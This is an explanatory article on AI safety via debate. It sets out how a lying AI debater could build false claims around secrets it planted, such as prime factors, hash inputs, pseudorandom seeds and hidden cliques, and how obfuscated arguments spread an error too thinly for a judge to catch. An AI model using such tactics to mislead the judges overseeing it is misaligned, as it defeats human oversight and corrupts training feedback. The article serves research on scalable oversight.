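# Planted trapdoors and cryptographic secrets held by a lying AI debater

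## The debate game and the cryptography behind hidden secrets

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, reads the exchange and picks a winner, which is then rewarded in training. Researchers class the method under scalable oversight, the study of how people can give accurate feedback on work they lack the skill or time to check. A judge who would miss the flaw in a false answer may still recognize it once a rival system points it out.

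That reasoning assumes that the opponent can find the flaw, and cryptography offers ways to prevent this. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody has published a feasible way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. A debater could build a problem around such a secret and then make a false claim that can be refuted only with the secret. The opponent might suspect the lie but have no evidence to show the judge.

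### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the debate game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater maximizes its own chance of winning. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. The researchers hoped that, if this claim holds, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, meaning any pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing its strategy alone. They left it to experiments to test whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

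"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the game informally with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that a passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. A debater that drops its argument and switches to Hawaii has conceded. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single path down it, on the theory that two strong opponents will each pick the best argument available.

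The debaters train by self-play, the method used to train AlphaZero to play Go. Copies of one model play each other and the learning algorithm reinforces the winning behavior, so each side faces a stronger opponent as the other improves. Irving and colleagues wanted the two sides closely matched, because a debater that far outclasses its opponent may be able to tell lies the opponent cannot refute. They therefore gave both sides the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a network's behavior. After training, the developer can use the model's opening answer without running the debate.

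The 2018 paper's small experiment used a judge program that had learned to recognize handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two debaters that saw the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had named in advance. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels that the debaters chose. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The liar was at a disadvantage because neither debater could misreport a pixel and both saw the same picture. Irving and colleagues turned the first of these constraints into a general condition, remarking that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. A planted secret removes the second constraint, since the liar then knows something the other debater doesn't.

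### One recursive debate

Long arguments also need recursion. The debaters pick one disputed sub-claim and debate it, then pick one of its sub-claims, and continue until they reach a claim the judge can decide. Irving and colleagues use counting prime numbers as an example.

There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose the dishonest debater claims seven. The rules make it give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven. The true counts are four below 8 and two from 8 to 15, so at least one of its counts must be false. If it gives four for the lower half and three for the upper, the honest debater points to the upper half. The dishonest debater splits that half into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and the honest debater points to the range from 12 to 15, where the only prime is 13. The dishonest debater then claims one prime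 in the pair 12 and 13 and one in the pair 14 and 15, and the honest debater points to the second pair. The dishonest debater now has to name 14 or 15 as a prime. It names 15, and the judge refutes this by dividing 15 by 3.

The judge has done a little addition and tested one number. Four halvings were enough for 16 numbers, and *n* halvings are enough for 2ⁿ, so the judge has little work to do even on ranges too large to count by hand. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes hypothetical code reviews that work the same way. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other objects to the value that one function returns. They trace the function down to a library call and then disagree about which version of the library is installed. A person can check the version without reading the rest of the code.

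*Writeup* reports that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tried recursive debate at OpenAI in late 2019, with human debaters arguing over tricky physics questions. Each round centered on one challenged objection from the round before, and the judge's verdict on the last round settled the whole debate. By default, an argument stood if the other debater could not show a flaw in it, a rule that matters a great deal here.

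The prime-counting debate shows what that default demands. At every split the honest debater had to know which half was wrong, which is trivial for numbers below 16. Counting the primes among all numbers of up to *n* binary digits takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps with the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite. At *n* = 200 the honest debater would therefore need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or roughly 10³⁰, while the judge would still need only 200 halvings and one test.

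### What the theorem assumes

To find out how far the game could reach in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H*, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question *q*. If a single system supplies an answer *x* and *H* checks it, the method handles questions of the form "is there an *x* with *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1?", which make up the class NP. If an opponent may reply with *y*, the form becomes "is there an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1?" Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns may itself grow polynomially, the game covers PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns, and the simulation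 of a physical process over exponentially many steps if the state at each step stays small. The theorem states that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play gives the right answer.

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, later extended the result to NEXP, roughly the problems whose correct answers have proofs of up to exponential length. It did so by adding cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of its opponent about an earlier statement. *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), found that for the problems debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. In the paper's construction, one debater writes out a computation in full, the other points to one step, and the judge checks that step.

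All of these theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and they use this assumption in the "for every *y*". A debater who gives an opening answer is claiming that no successful rebuttal exists, but the judge sees only that the opponent produced none. An opponent with unlimited power finds a rebuttal whenever there is one, so if it produces none, none exists. It could also factor any number and undo any code by trying all the possibilities, so nobody could keep a mathematical secret from it.

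Real debaters are trained networks that run for a limited number of steps. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and did not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) noted that the early theory leaves open whether a dishonest debater gains an advantage once computation is limited. By 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and other co-authors had called the assumption of unlimited computing power too strong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might one day argue that a debate-trained system is safe. It requires that honesty remain the best strategy for debaters with realistic limits. Otherwise training may never reach the equilibrium that the theory describes.

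Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters would have clever internal shortcuts and could explain small parts of them to the judge. After their experience with human debates, they concluded that if the honest debater has limited resources, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater can verify with those resources. One cause is the obfuscated argument, which both debaters know is flawed even though neither can find the flawed step. A planted secret is a different problem because the dishonest debater knows exactly where the flaw is. Theorists have since designed protocols in which the honest side can win with feasible computation, but these protocols require longer written arguments or work only for some problems. They also need an honest opponent, and in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) call this a strong assumption.

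### Five definitions

A **witness** is a short piece of information that lets anyone check a claim quickly. Formally, *x* is a yes-instance of a problem exactly when *M*(*x*, *w*) = 1 for some witness *w* whose length is polynomial in that of *x*, where *M* is a fast checking program. For example, a factor other than 1 and the number itself is a witness that a number is composite. Witnesses can also be informal. In the post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the question is whether caffeine improves students' learning, and the witness is a research plan and its justification.

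To isolate the gap between checking and finding, Chiesa and colleagues use a table with 2^m rows and *m* columns, filled with random bits, and the claim that some row contains only zeros. The witness is the label of such a row. Anyone who has the label can check the claim by looking up *m* bits. Anyone without it has to search the rows, each of which has a 2^(−m) chance of being all zeros, independently of the others, so at *m* = 100 the search is hopeless.

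A **one-way function** is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. Formally, for a random *x* and any feasible algorithm *A*, the probability that *f*(*A*(*f*(*x*))) = *f*(*x*) is negligible. A cryptography course at MIT teaches students to think of *f*(*x*) as a problem and *x* as its solution. Someone who wants a hard problem with a known solution can pick *x* first and then publish *f*(*x*). Because the maker never has to solve the problem, they can hold a solution that an equally or even more capable opponent may be unable to find. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is itself unproven, but P ≠ NP is not known to imply that one-way functions exist. It guarantees only that some instances are hard, whereas a planted problem has to be hard in the typical case.

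A **trapdoor function** *f* is easy to invert with a secret *t*: Inv(*t*, *f*(*x*)) = *x*. The standard example, used in a Boston University cryptography course, is RSA, where *f*(*x*) is the remainder when *x*^e is divided by *n*, the product of two primes. If *n* = 55 and *e* = 3, then *f*(7) = 13, because 7^3 = 343, which leaves remainder 13. The secret exponent is 27, and 13^27 leaves remainder 7. Anyone who knows that 55 is 5 times 11 can easily compute the 27, but when *n* has several hundred digits, there is no known feasible way to do so without the factors. The holder of a trapdoor can solve every problem in the family, including those an opponent makes up, while the maker of an ordinary one-way problem knows only the solution to that problem.

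A hash function scrambles data of any length into a short string. Given a public hash function *H* and an output *h*, a **hash preimage** is an input *x* with *H*(*x*) = *h*. For a good hash function with 256-bit outputs, finding an input that produces a particular *h* takes on the order of 2²⁵⁶ attempts. No one has proved that the hash functions in common use are secure. People trust them because years of attacks have failed, though cryptanalysts have broken some older hash functions.

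Last, a **pseudorandom generator** *G* stretches a short random seed *s* into a longer string that no feasible test can tell from a random one. Formally, for every feasible test *D*, the difference between Pr[*D*(*G*(*s*)) = 1] and Pr[*D*(*u*) = 1], with *u* truly random, is negligible. Even so, if *G* turns 128 bits into 256, at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings have a seed, so a random string almost certainly has none. The seed is the witness that a string came from *G*. Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, according to lecture notes from the University of New Mexico, so this definition adds no new assumption.

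### Claims that something exists and claims that nothing does

A debater can end a dispute over whether a witness exists by producing it, but has nothing comparable to produce when claiming that there is none. If that claim is false, the obvious way to refute it is to find the witness.

Suppose the dishonest debater falsely claims that some row in the table of random bits is all zeros. The judge asks for the row's label, and any label the debater gives fails the check, so the lie is exposed without any work by the honest debater. Now suppose such a row exists and the dishonest debater denies it. To refute the denial, the honest debater must find the row's label among 2^m candidates, which is infeasible unless somebody has told it where to look. If it can't find the label, the liar wins, because an unrefuted argument stands.

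Some problems escape this because a "no" has a checkable proof just as a "yes" does, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues built their main 2025 results on that class. Others escape because a shortcut can show that a witness exists without producing it. Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that a fast test shows to be composite, though no one has found its factors. A dishonest debater would therefore gain nothing by calling such a number prime. It would need a denial that no known shortcut can expose, and a debater that designs the problem itself can look for a problem that allows one.

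## How a false claim is built around a secret

A dishonest debater can make a false claim that its opponent can't refute by choosing the refutation first. It picks a secret *w*, computes a public object *x* = *f*(*w*) using a one-way function *f*, and puts *x* into the debate. Then it makes a false statement about *x* that only *w* would disprove. It can claim that no such *w* exists or, if everyone can tell that some *w* must exist, give a false description of it.

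The debater has to choose the secret first and then build the claim from it. A debater that starts from a number or a hash supplied by somebody else has no secret and knows no more about that number or hash than its opponent does.

A one-way function is not enough to hide a lie, because a shortcut may refute the claim without inverting the function. For example, if a debater claims that a composite number is prime, a fast primality test can refute the claim without finding the factors. The dishonest debater therefore also needs an object that no feasible test can distinguish from one for which the claim is true. The constructions in this section differ mainly in how well they meet this requirement.

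### Two primes and their product

Let the secret be the primes 83 and 97. The dishonest debater multiplies them, publishes 8051, and says that 8051 is prime.

The judge can catch this lie, however large the number, by using a theorem that Pierre de Fermat stated in 1640. If *N* is prime and *a* is not a multiple of *N*, then *a*^(*N*−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by *N*. For *N* = 8051 and *a* = 2, the remainder is 2274, so 8051 is not prime. The calculation takes a dozen squarings and a few doublings. A 2048-bit number needs only about two thousand squarings, which an ordinary computer finishes in well under a second. Some rare composite numbers pass Fermat's test, but a refinement called the Miller–Rabin test catches them.

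The dishonest debater therefore needs a narrower claim, such as "8051 has no factor between 80 and 89". This is false because of 83, and at this size the opponent can refute it with ten divisions. The opponent could also notice that 8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7², which factors as (90 − 7)(90 + 7). That trick works only because the two primes are close together, which large primes picked at random almost never are.

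Now let the secret be two random 1024-bit primes *p* and *q*, with a 2048-bit product *N*. The dishonest debater picks an interval around *p* that covers a thousandth of all 1024-bit numbers and claims that *N* has no factor in it. The interval contains about 2¹⁰¹³ numbers, so the honest debater can't try them all. The primality test shows that *N* has factors, but not where they are. If the honest debater assumed the interval was random, it would estimate the chance of a factor inside at about 1 in 500, since each of the two factors would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling there. Given only *N* and the interval, the false claim would therefore seem probably true.

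A smaller interval makes the lie look even more plausible, but an interval of about 2⁵¹² numbers or fewer would let the honest debater find the factor. This is because Don Coppersmith published a method in 1996 that quickly recovers *p* from the top half of its digits. The dishonest debater doesn't need an interval nearly that small.

Recursion doesn't help the honest debater here. In the prime-counting debate, the honest debater won by pointing to the wrong half at every split. In this debate, the dishonest debater splits its interval in two and says that neither half contains a factor. One of these statements is false, and the honest debater has to guess which. It would need about 500 correct guesses in a row before the interval was small enough for Coppersmith's method to find *p*. A single wrong guess would take the debate into an interval that has no factor, where the dishonest debater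 is telling the truth. Barnes and Christiano use a similar split in their example about the number RSA-2048, though neither debater knows the factors in that example.

The other option is to misdescribe the factors. Since 8051 ends in 1, its two prime factors must end in 1 and 1, 9 and 9, or 3 and 7, so the smaller one could end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. The dishonest debater says that the smaller factor does not end in 3. This is true of about three in four products like this one, but it is false here.

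With large primes, the debater can make a false claim look as likely as it wants. A large prime can have any of 400,000 six-digit endings, all about equally common, so the claim that the smaller factor, *p*, does not end in a particular six digits looks almost certain to be true. An opponent who assumes the claim is false learns the last six digits of *p* but still has about 300 digits to find.

RSA-896, a 270-digit number published as a factoring challenge, is a real case of the same uncertainty. It ends in 1, and until recently the last digit of its smaller factor was not publicly known. Weis (2026) gives both factors in *RSA-896*, and each ends in 9.

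### How large the number has to be

Stephen Weis factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 on September 19, 2026, using Anthropic's AI model Claude. It was still the public factoring record on December 1, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA. The 829-bit RSA-250 had held the record from 2020 until Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on September 3.

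Both September records came from faster engineering on graphics processors (GPUs), with no new mathematics. Lu used the general number field sieve, the standard algorithm for numbers of this size. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) puts the computation at about 4,900 GPU-days, or roughly $414,000. *New RSA number factored* estimates that a 2048-bit number would take about 10¹⁰ times as much work as RSA-260. At Lu's prices, that would cost about $4 quadrillion, assuming nobody finds a better algorithm.

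A dishonest debater doesn't need a 2048-bit number, though. The number only has to be too large for the honest debater to break with the computation available in one debate, and a system that plays many thousands of debates in training can't use 4,900 GPU-days on each. A number well below the public record would be large enough.

Factoring is hard for all known methods, but nobody has proved that it must be. In late November 2026, rumors spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor on ordinary computers. Reuters' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026) reported that no AI company had made the claim publicly and that experts were skeptical. Anthropic published a cryptography paper on November 30, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) explains that it concerned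 theoretical attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two newer schemes meant to resist quantum computers, and had nothing to do with RSA. If a fast method existed and both debaters could run it, every planted secret in this family would stop working, because the honest debater could factor *N*.

A large enough quantum computer would do the same, because Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm factors in polynomial time on such a machine, but nobody has built one. Estimates of the necessary size have fallen sharply. For RSA-2048, Chip.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026) gives about 20 million physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) in 2019, under a million in a 2025 estimate by Craig Gidney of Google, and 22,593 in a recent estimate led by the French company Alice & Bob, with a running time of 3.14 days. These estimates assume different kinds of machine, so the drop doesn't measure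 progress in hardware.

The lowest estimate also depends on a very optimistic error rate. According to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*, the Alice & Bob preprint assumes that a qubit goes 100 years without one type of error, while the company's researchers have reported an average of 44 minutes. If the interval were about an hour, the estimate would rise to roughly 45,000 qubits. The largest array so far has 6,100 qubits and can't run this kind of calculation.

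An honest debater with access to such a machine could refute a false statement about the factors of *N* within days. A dishonest debater could get around this by using a secret that doesn't depend on factoring. For the hash functions and random-looking strings described next, the best general quantum attack is Grover's search algorithm, which cuts 2^*k* attempts to about 2^(*k*/2). Doubling the length of the secret offsets this speedup.

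### An input that hashes to a given output

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function that turns any text into 256 bits. Its output for "abc" begins ba7816bf in hexadecimal. A dishonest debater could publish the whole output and claim that no string of three lowercase letters produces it. There are only 17,576 such strings, and an opponent who tried them in alphabetical order would reach "abc" on the 29th attempt.

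With 30 random letters instead of three, there are about 2¹⁴¹ strings to try. The debater computes *y* from its own string and then claims that no string of 30 lowercase letters hashes to *y*. That string would refute the claim, but only the dishonest debater has it.

The restriction to 30 lowercase letters makes the false claim harder to refute. If the lying debater had said that no input of any kind hashes to *y*, the honest debater could answer that there are far more possible inputs than outputs, so some input almost certainly does, and a judge could follow that argument without seeing the input. To measure the restriction's effect, let *M* be the number of inputs the claim covers and *K* the number of possible outputs, here 2²⁵⁶. If the hash function behaves like a random one, the chance that none of the *M* inputs hashes to a particular output is (1 − 1/*K*)^*M*, which is close to e^(−*M*/*K*).

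When *M* is much larger than *K*, this chance is practically zero and the lie is obvious. When they are equal, the chance is about 37%, so the claim is plausible but more likely false than true. For strings of 30 lowercase letters, *M*/*K* is about 2⁻¹¹⁵, so the claim is true of practically every output except those that somebody deliberately computed from such a string. The dishonest debater does best when the set of inputs is far smaller than the set of outputs but still much too large to search, as it is here.

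The dishonest debater might be unable to deny that a given output of the function *f* has an input, for instance because *f* is one-to-one and every possible output has an input. It can then lie about the input instead. Suppose the secret input is the bit string 1011, and the debate is about whether the bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 contain an even or odd number of ones. Those bits are 1, 0 and 1, so the number is even, and the dishonest debater says it is odd.

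In 1989 Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved that a lie of this kind is available with every one-way function. Given *f*(*w*) and a random choice of positions in *w*, no feasible algorithm can do noticeably better than a coin flip at predicting whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. If one could, its predictions could be used to reconstruct *w*, and *f* would not be one-way. The dishonest debater can therefore lie about this parity without searching for a property of its secret that is hard to work out, and the honest debater can do little better than guess.

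These two lies differ in whether a truthful debater could prove the same claim when it is true. If *w* has an odd number of ones in the chosen positions, the debater who holds *w* can reveal it and everyone can check. The same goes for true claims about the factors of *N*. But if no 30-letter string hashes to *y* because *y* came from coin flips, the debater has nothing to reveal, and the only known proof is to hash all 2¹⁴¹ strings.

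### A string that only looks random

Consider a function that takes a two-digit seed, raises it to the fifth power, and keeps the last four digits. The seed 37 gives 69,343,957, so the output is 3957. There are 100 seeds and 10,000 four-digit strings, so at least 99% of the strings have no seed. A dishonest debater who publishes 3957 and says "this string has no seed" is making a false claim that would be true of almost any other string.

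This toy generator is a poor one because a fifth power always ends in the same digit as the number itself. An opponent who sees 3957 knows that any seed must end in 7 and has only ten candidates to try. The output of a good pseudorandom generator *G* gives no such clue. The dishonest debater picks a 128-bit seed *s*, publishes the 256-bit string *G*(*s*), and denies that the string has a seed.

The denial is true of all but one string in 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which may convince a judge, but this figure only applies to a string drawn at random. If the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the debater made the string from a seed, then the chance that the string has a seed is also about 10%. Examining the string can't usefully change this estimate, because every feasible test gives almost the same results on strings from *G* as on random ones. The useful evidence is about how the string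 came to be in the debate.

One can also show that the honest debater can't reliably win by arguing well. Suppose it had a feasible strategy that won whenever the string had a seed, in front of a judge who ruled correctly when the string had none. Then anyone could test whether a string was random by running the debate on it, with a stand-in for the dishonest debater claiming "this string has no seed". The honest debater would win on strings from *G* and the stand-in would win on random strings, so the result would tell the two kinds of string apart, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out.

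The argument assumes that the judge is also feasible to run, and that the dishonest debater says nothing that depends on the seed. If the rules forced it to answer questions that require the seed, the stand-in could not answer them, and the proof would not apply. The argument shows that the judge must treat the planted string and the random one alike, but not which side wins. A judge who rejects the claim in order to catch liars will also reject it when an honest debater truthfully makes it about a string of coin flips.

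### A hidden group in a network

The last construction hides a pattern in a network. A random network can be made by taking *n* points and flipping a coin for each pair to decide whether to join them with a line. A clique is a set of points in which every two share a line. The largest clique in such a network has about 2 log₂ *n* points. For a million points the formula gives about 40, and the true figure is a little lower.

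A dishonest debater can secretly pick 200 of the million points, add every missing line between them, and claim that the network has no clique of 200 points. The chance of such a clique in an untampered random network is below 2⁻¹⁷⁰⁰⁰, so the claim is true of practically every such network. The witness is the list of the 200 points, and a judge who had it could disprove the claim by checking that all 19,900 pairs are joined.

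A large planted clique is easy to find. Each point in a random network of a million has about 500,000 lines, and this number typically varies by about 500 from point to point. A point in a planted clique of 200 gains only about 100 lines, too few to stand out from this variation. A point in a clique of 5,000 would gain about 2,500, so an opponent could find most of the clique by listing the points with the most lines. More refined methods that use the whole pattern of lines can find cliques as small as about √*n*, here 1,000. No one has found a polynomial-time algorithm for sizes between 2 log₂ *n* and √*n*, so the dishonest debater plants a clique in that range.

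Still, a planted clique hides a secret less well than a good hash function does. An opponent can try every set of about 2 log₂ *n* points. If a set lies wholly inside the clique, hardly any point outside the clique is joined to all of its members, so the points that are joined to all of them give the rest of the clique. The number of sets to try, about *n*^(2 log₂ *n*), grows faster than any power of *n* but far more slowly than the 2^*k* attempts needed to guess a *k*-bit secret.

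A random network of 1,000 points contains a few hundred billion cliques of all sizes, few enough for a computer to check them all. One with a million points contains around 10⁴⁷, which is too many to check, but recording which of its pairs have lines takes about 60 gigabytes. The dishonest debater would have to introduce a network that large into the debate to get protection comparable to a 256-bit string's. Cryptographers have also relied on planted cliques much less than on factoring or hash functions, so the lack of a known fast algorithm is weaker evidence that none exists.

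### The claims compared

The table lists each false claim at a size where searching for the secret is infeasible. The first column of answers shows what the honest debater can work out from the object alone, ignoring any suspicion about where it came from. The last column shows whether a short proof would exist if the same kind of claim were true, regardless of who might hold it.

| False claim | Does the honest debater know it is false? | Can it show why? | Does a true version have a short proof? |
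|---|---|---|---|
| *N* is prime | Yes, from a fast test | Yes, the judge can repeat the test | Yes, and a fast test also settles it |
| *N* has no factor in a given interval | No, and the claim may look very likely | No | Yes, the prime factors of *N* |
| The smaller factor of *N* does not end in 3 | No, it looks true with odds of about three to one | No | Yes, the prime factors of *N* |
| No string of 30 lowercase letters hashes to *y* | No, it is true of nearly every *y* | No | None known |
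| The input to a one-to-one function has an odd number of ones in the chosen positions | No, the odds are even | No | Yes, the input |
| This 256-bit string has no 128-bit seed | No, it is true of all but at most one string in 2¹²⁸ | No | None known |
| This network of a million points has no clique of 200 | No, it is true of nearly every random network | No known feasible way | None known |

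## Flaws the liar knows and flaws neither debater can find

All the lies described so far come from a debater that chose a secret before it spoke. Recursive debate has a better-known weakness, the obfuscated argument, in which the dishonest debater has no secret and neither debater can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano named the problem in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions.

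### People debating physics

In these experiments the debaters understood physics that the judge did not. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts (it stays the same). One debater argued honestly for the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

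In the early debates, the debaters took turns writing messages of up to 350 characters. The researchers worried that crowd workers would rush through the transcripts, so they switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the conversation away from weak points in the argument.

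The researchers then added recursion, which made it harder to change the subject, but the dishonest debater could still exploit ambiguous words. In the ice question, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it, and the dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the claim under attack. Cross-examination addressed this by forcing the debater to settle on one meaning.

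One dishonest tactic survived all of these rules. In a question about how far water squirts from two pipes, Barnes played both sides. Her honest side was confident that the distances were equal if no energy was lost, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Her dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. That principle also assumes that no energy is lost, so the argument had to contain a mistake, but Barnes couldn't find it from either side.

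By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied. They published examples for the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree of sub-questions in which the dishonest answers at one level together support the dishonest answer above them. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every node, and at the early branches it was unclear which half contained it.

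A dishonest debater can pick a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. The sub-claim must sound like something an honest debater would say and be strong enough to support the answer if everyone accepts it. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, defending each statement with further sub-claims chosen in the same way. After many rounds, it has either a true claim to defend or enough false assumptions to make the wrong answer easy to support.

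A judge could not recognize these arguments by their length, because honest arguments were long too. Barnes and Christiano drew two partial trees for correct answers, and each had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree filled in. The two sides' probabilities for the claims at the ends of the branches differed by at most about four percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a physics claim, which Barnes and Christiano considered too much to ask.

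An honest debater's real reasons may not help it either. An expert often trusts a shortcut because it has worked on many similar problems, but a judge can't check that experience, so the expert has to give a longer argument that it never used itself. One debater then says that the whole argument is sound, and the other says that it probably contains an error somewhere. Checking individual steps rarely shows the judge who is right, because almost every step of an obfuscated argument is correct, as is every step of an honest one.

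Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw were the argument wrong, either because the argument is small enough to search or because only a large number of flaws could overturn it. In complexity theory, this limits debate to the class MA. Irving and others had warned years earlier that the best play might be infeasible to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that people can often exploit this in ordinary-language debates.

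Their evidence for this was a few worked examples and their own judgment. Barnes told Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" the effect. They had written a number of such arguments, looked them over and decided that a person could get good at this with practice. She also said that an argument about mechanics might strike her as fishy, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. A reader of the 2020 post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the published examples, and the answer was "not systematically". The physics debates therefore show that intelligent people can write an argument whose flaw they can't find themselves, but not how often an equally skilled opponent would miss the flaw, or whether a trained model would be better or worse than a person at writing such arguments.

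### Two ranges for the factors of RSA-2048

To illustrate the problem, Barnes and Christiano ask whether the number RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a fast primality test, which shows that the number is composite. The debater then proves first that a certain lemma is true, and second that the lemma implies the test is always right when it calls a number composite.

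The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than *X*.

The lying debater chooses *X* so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two claims are equally likely to be true. At least one must be false, and exactly one is false if both ranges stop at the square root of RSA-2048, because only the smaller prime factor lies below it. The honest debater knows from the primality test that there is a false claim, but can't tell which one to attack. If it could reliably tell, it could ask itself the same question about smaller and smaller ranges and find the factor after about a thousand halvings.

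The dishonest debater can then copy the honest debater's complaint by saying that one of the two steps in the reliability proof is wrong but that it can't tell which. Each debater now accuses the other of a mistake that the accuser can't locate. Further rounds of debate don't settle this, because every path ends at a small statement that one debater calls true and the other calls true with high probability. The judge could tell the arguments apart by checking enough steps, but with that much computation there would be no need for a debate, because both debaters could write out their entire proofs for a model trained to imitate a human checker to read.

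Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause trouble in a real debate. The honest debater could point out that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. The dishonest debater's failure to find a mistake is therefore good evidence that the proof is right, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor is very weak evidence that there isn't one. A judge could learn to distrust any argument that divides up a huge search space and denies that each part contains anything. Barnes and Christiano saw no such pattern in the physics debates. They also noted that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, so even a proof that has withstood scrutiny may contain an error.

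The rule does no harm when the question is whether RSA-2048 is composite, because a primality test has already shown that it is. No such test exists for hash outputs and random-looking strings, so the rule would again reject true denials along with false ones.

### How the doubt gets spread out

Barnes and Christiano also give a construction in formal logic that spreads a single error evenly over as many statements as the dishonest debater wants. Let *F* be the false claim it has to defend, for example "91 is prime" (91 is 7 times 13). It picks a statement *A* that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true. Let *A* be "the 10³⁰th binary digit of π is 1", since nobody has computed that digit. The dishonest debater then claims:

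1. *A* is true.
2. *A* implies *F*.

Suppose a lying debater holds a secret binary digit and makes two claims: the digit is 1, and if the digit is 1, then 91 is prime. Together these claims prove that 91 is prime, and exactly one of them is false. If the digit is 1, the first claim is true and the second is false. If the digit is 0, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. The honest debater knows that one claim is false but, without knowing the digit, considers each equally likely to be the false one.

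In the next round the debater defends each claim with two more. To support *A*, it picks another 50% statement *B* and claims that *B* implies *A*, and that if *B* implies *A*, then *A* is true. It uses a third statement, *C*, to defend "*A* implies *F*" in the same way. There are now four statements, and still only one is false. Which one it is depends on *A*, *B* and *C*:

| *A* is | The other digit | The only false statement |
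|---|---|---|
| False | *B* is true | *B* ⇒ *A* |
| False | *B* is false | (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* |
| True | *C* is true | *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |
| True | *C* is false | (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |

The four cases are equally likely. Each further round doubles the number of statements and leaves one error among them, so after *k* rounds a given statement is false with probability 2^(−*k*). That is about one in a thousand after ten rounds and one in a million after twenty. A judge who checked a thousand randomly chosen statements after twenty rounds would have about a 0.1% chance of finding the error.

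This construction shows how thinly an error can be spread, but it would make a poor argument in a real debate. Its statements get longer as it goes on, but recursion is meant to reach statements simple enough for a judge to decide. Few people would also accept that a digit of π is relevant to whether 91 is prime. This is why the recipe for physics requires sub-claims that are relevant and sound honest.

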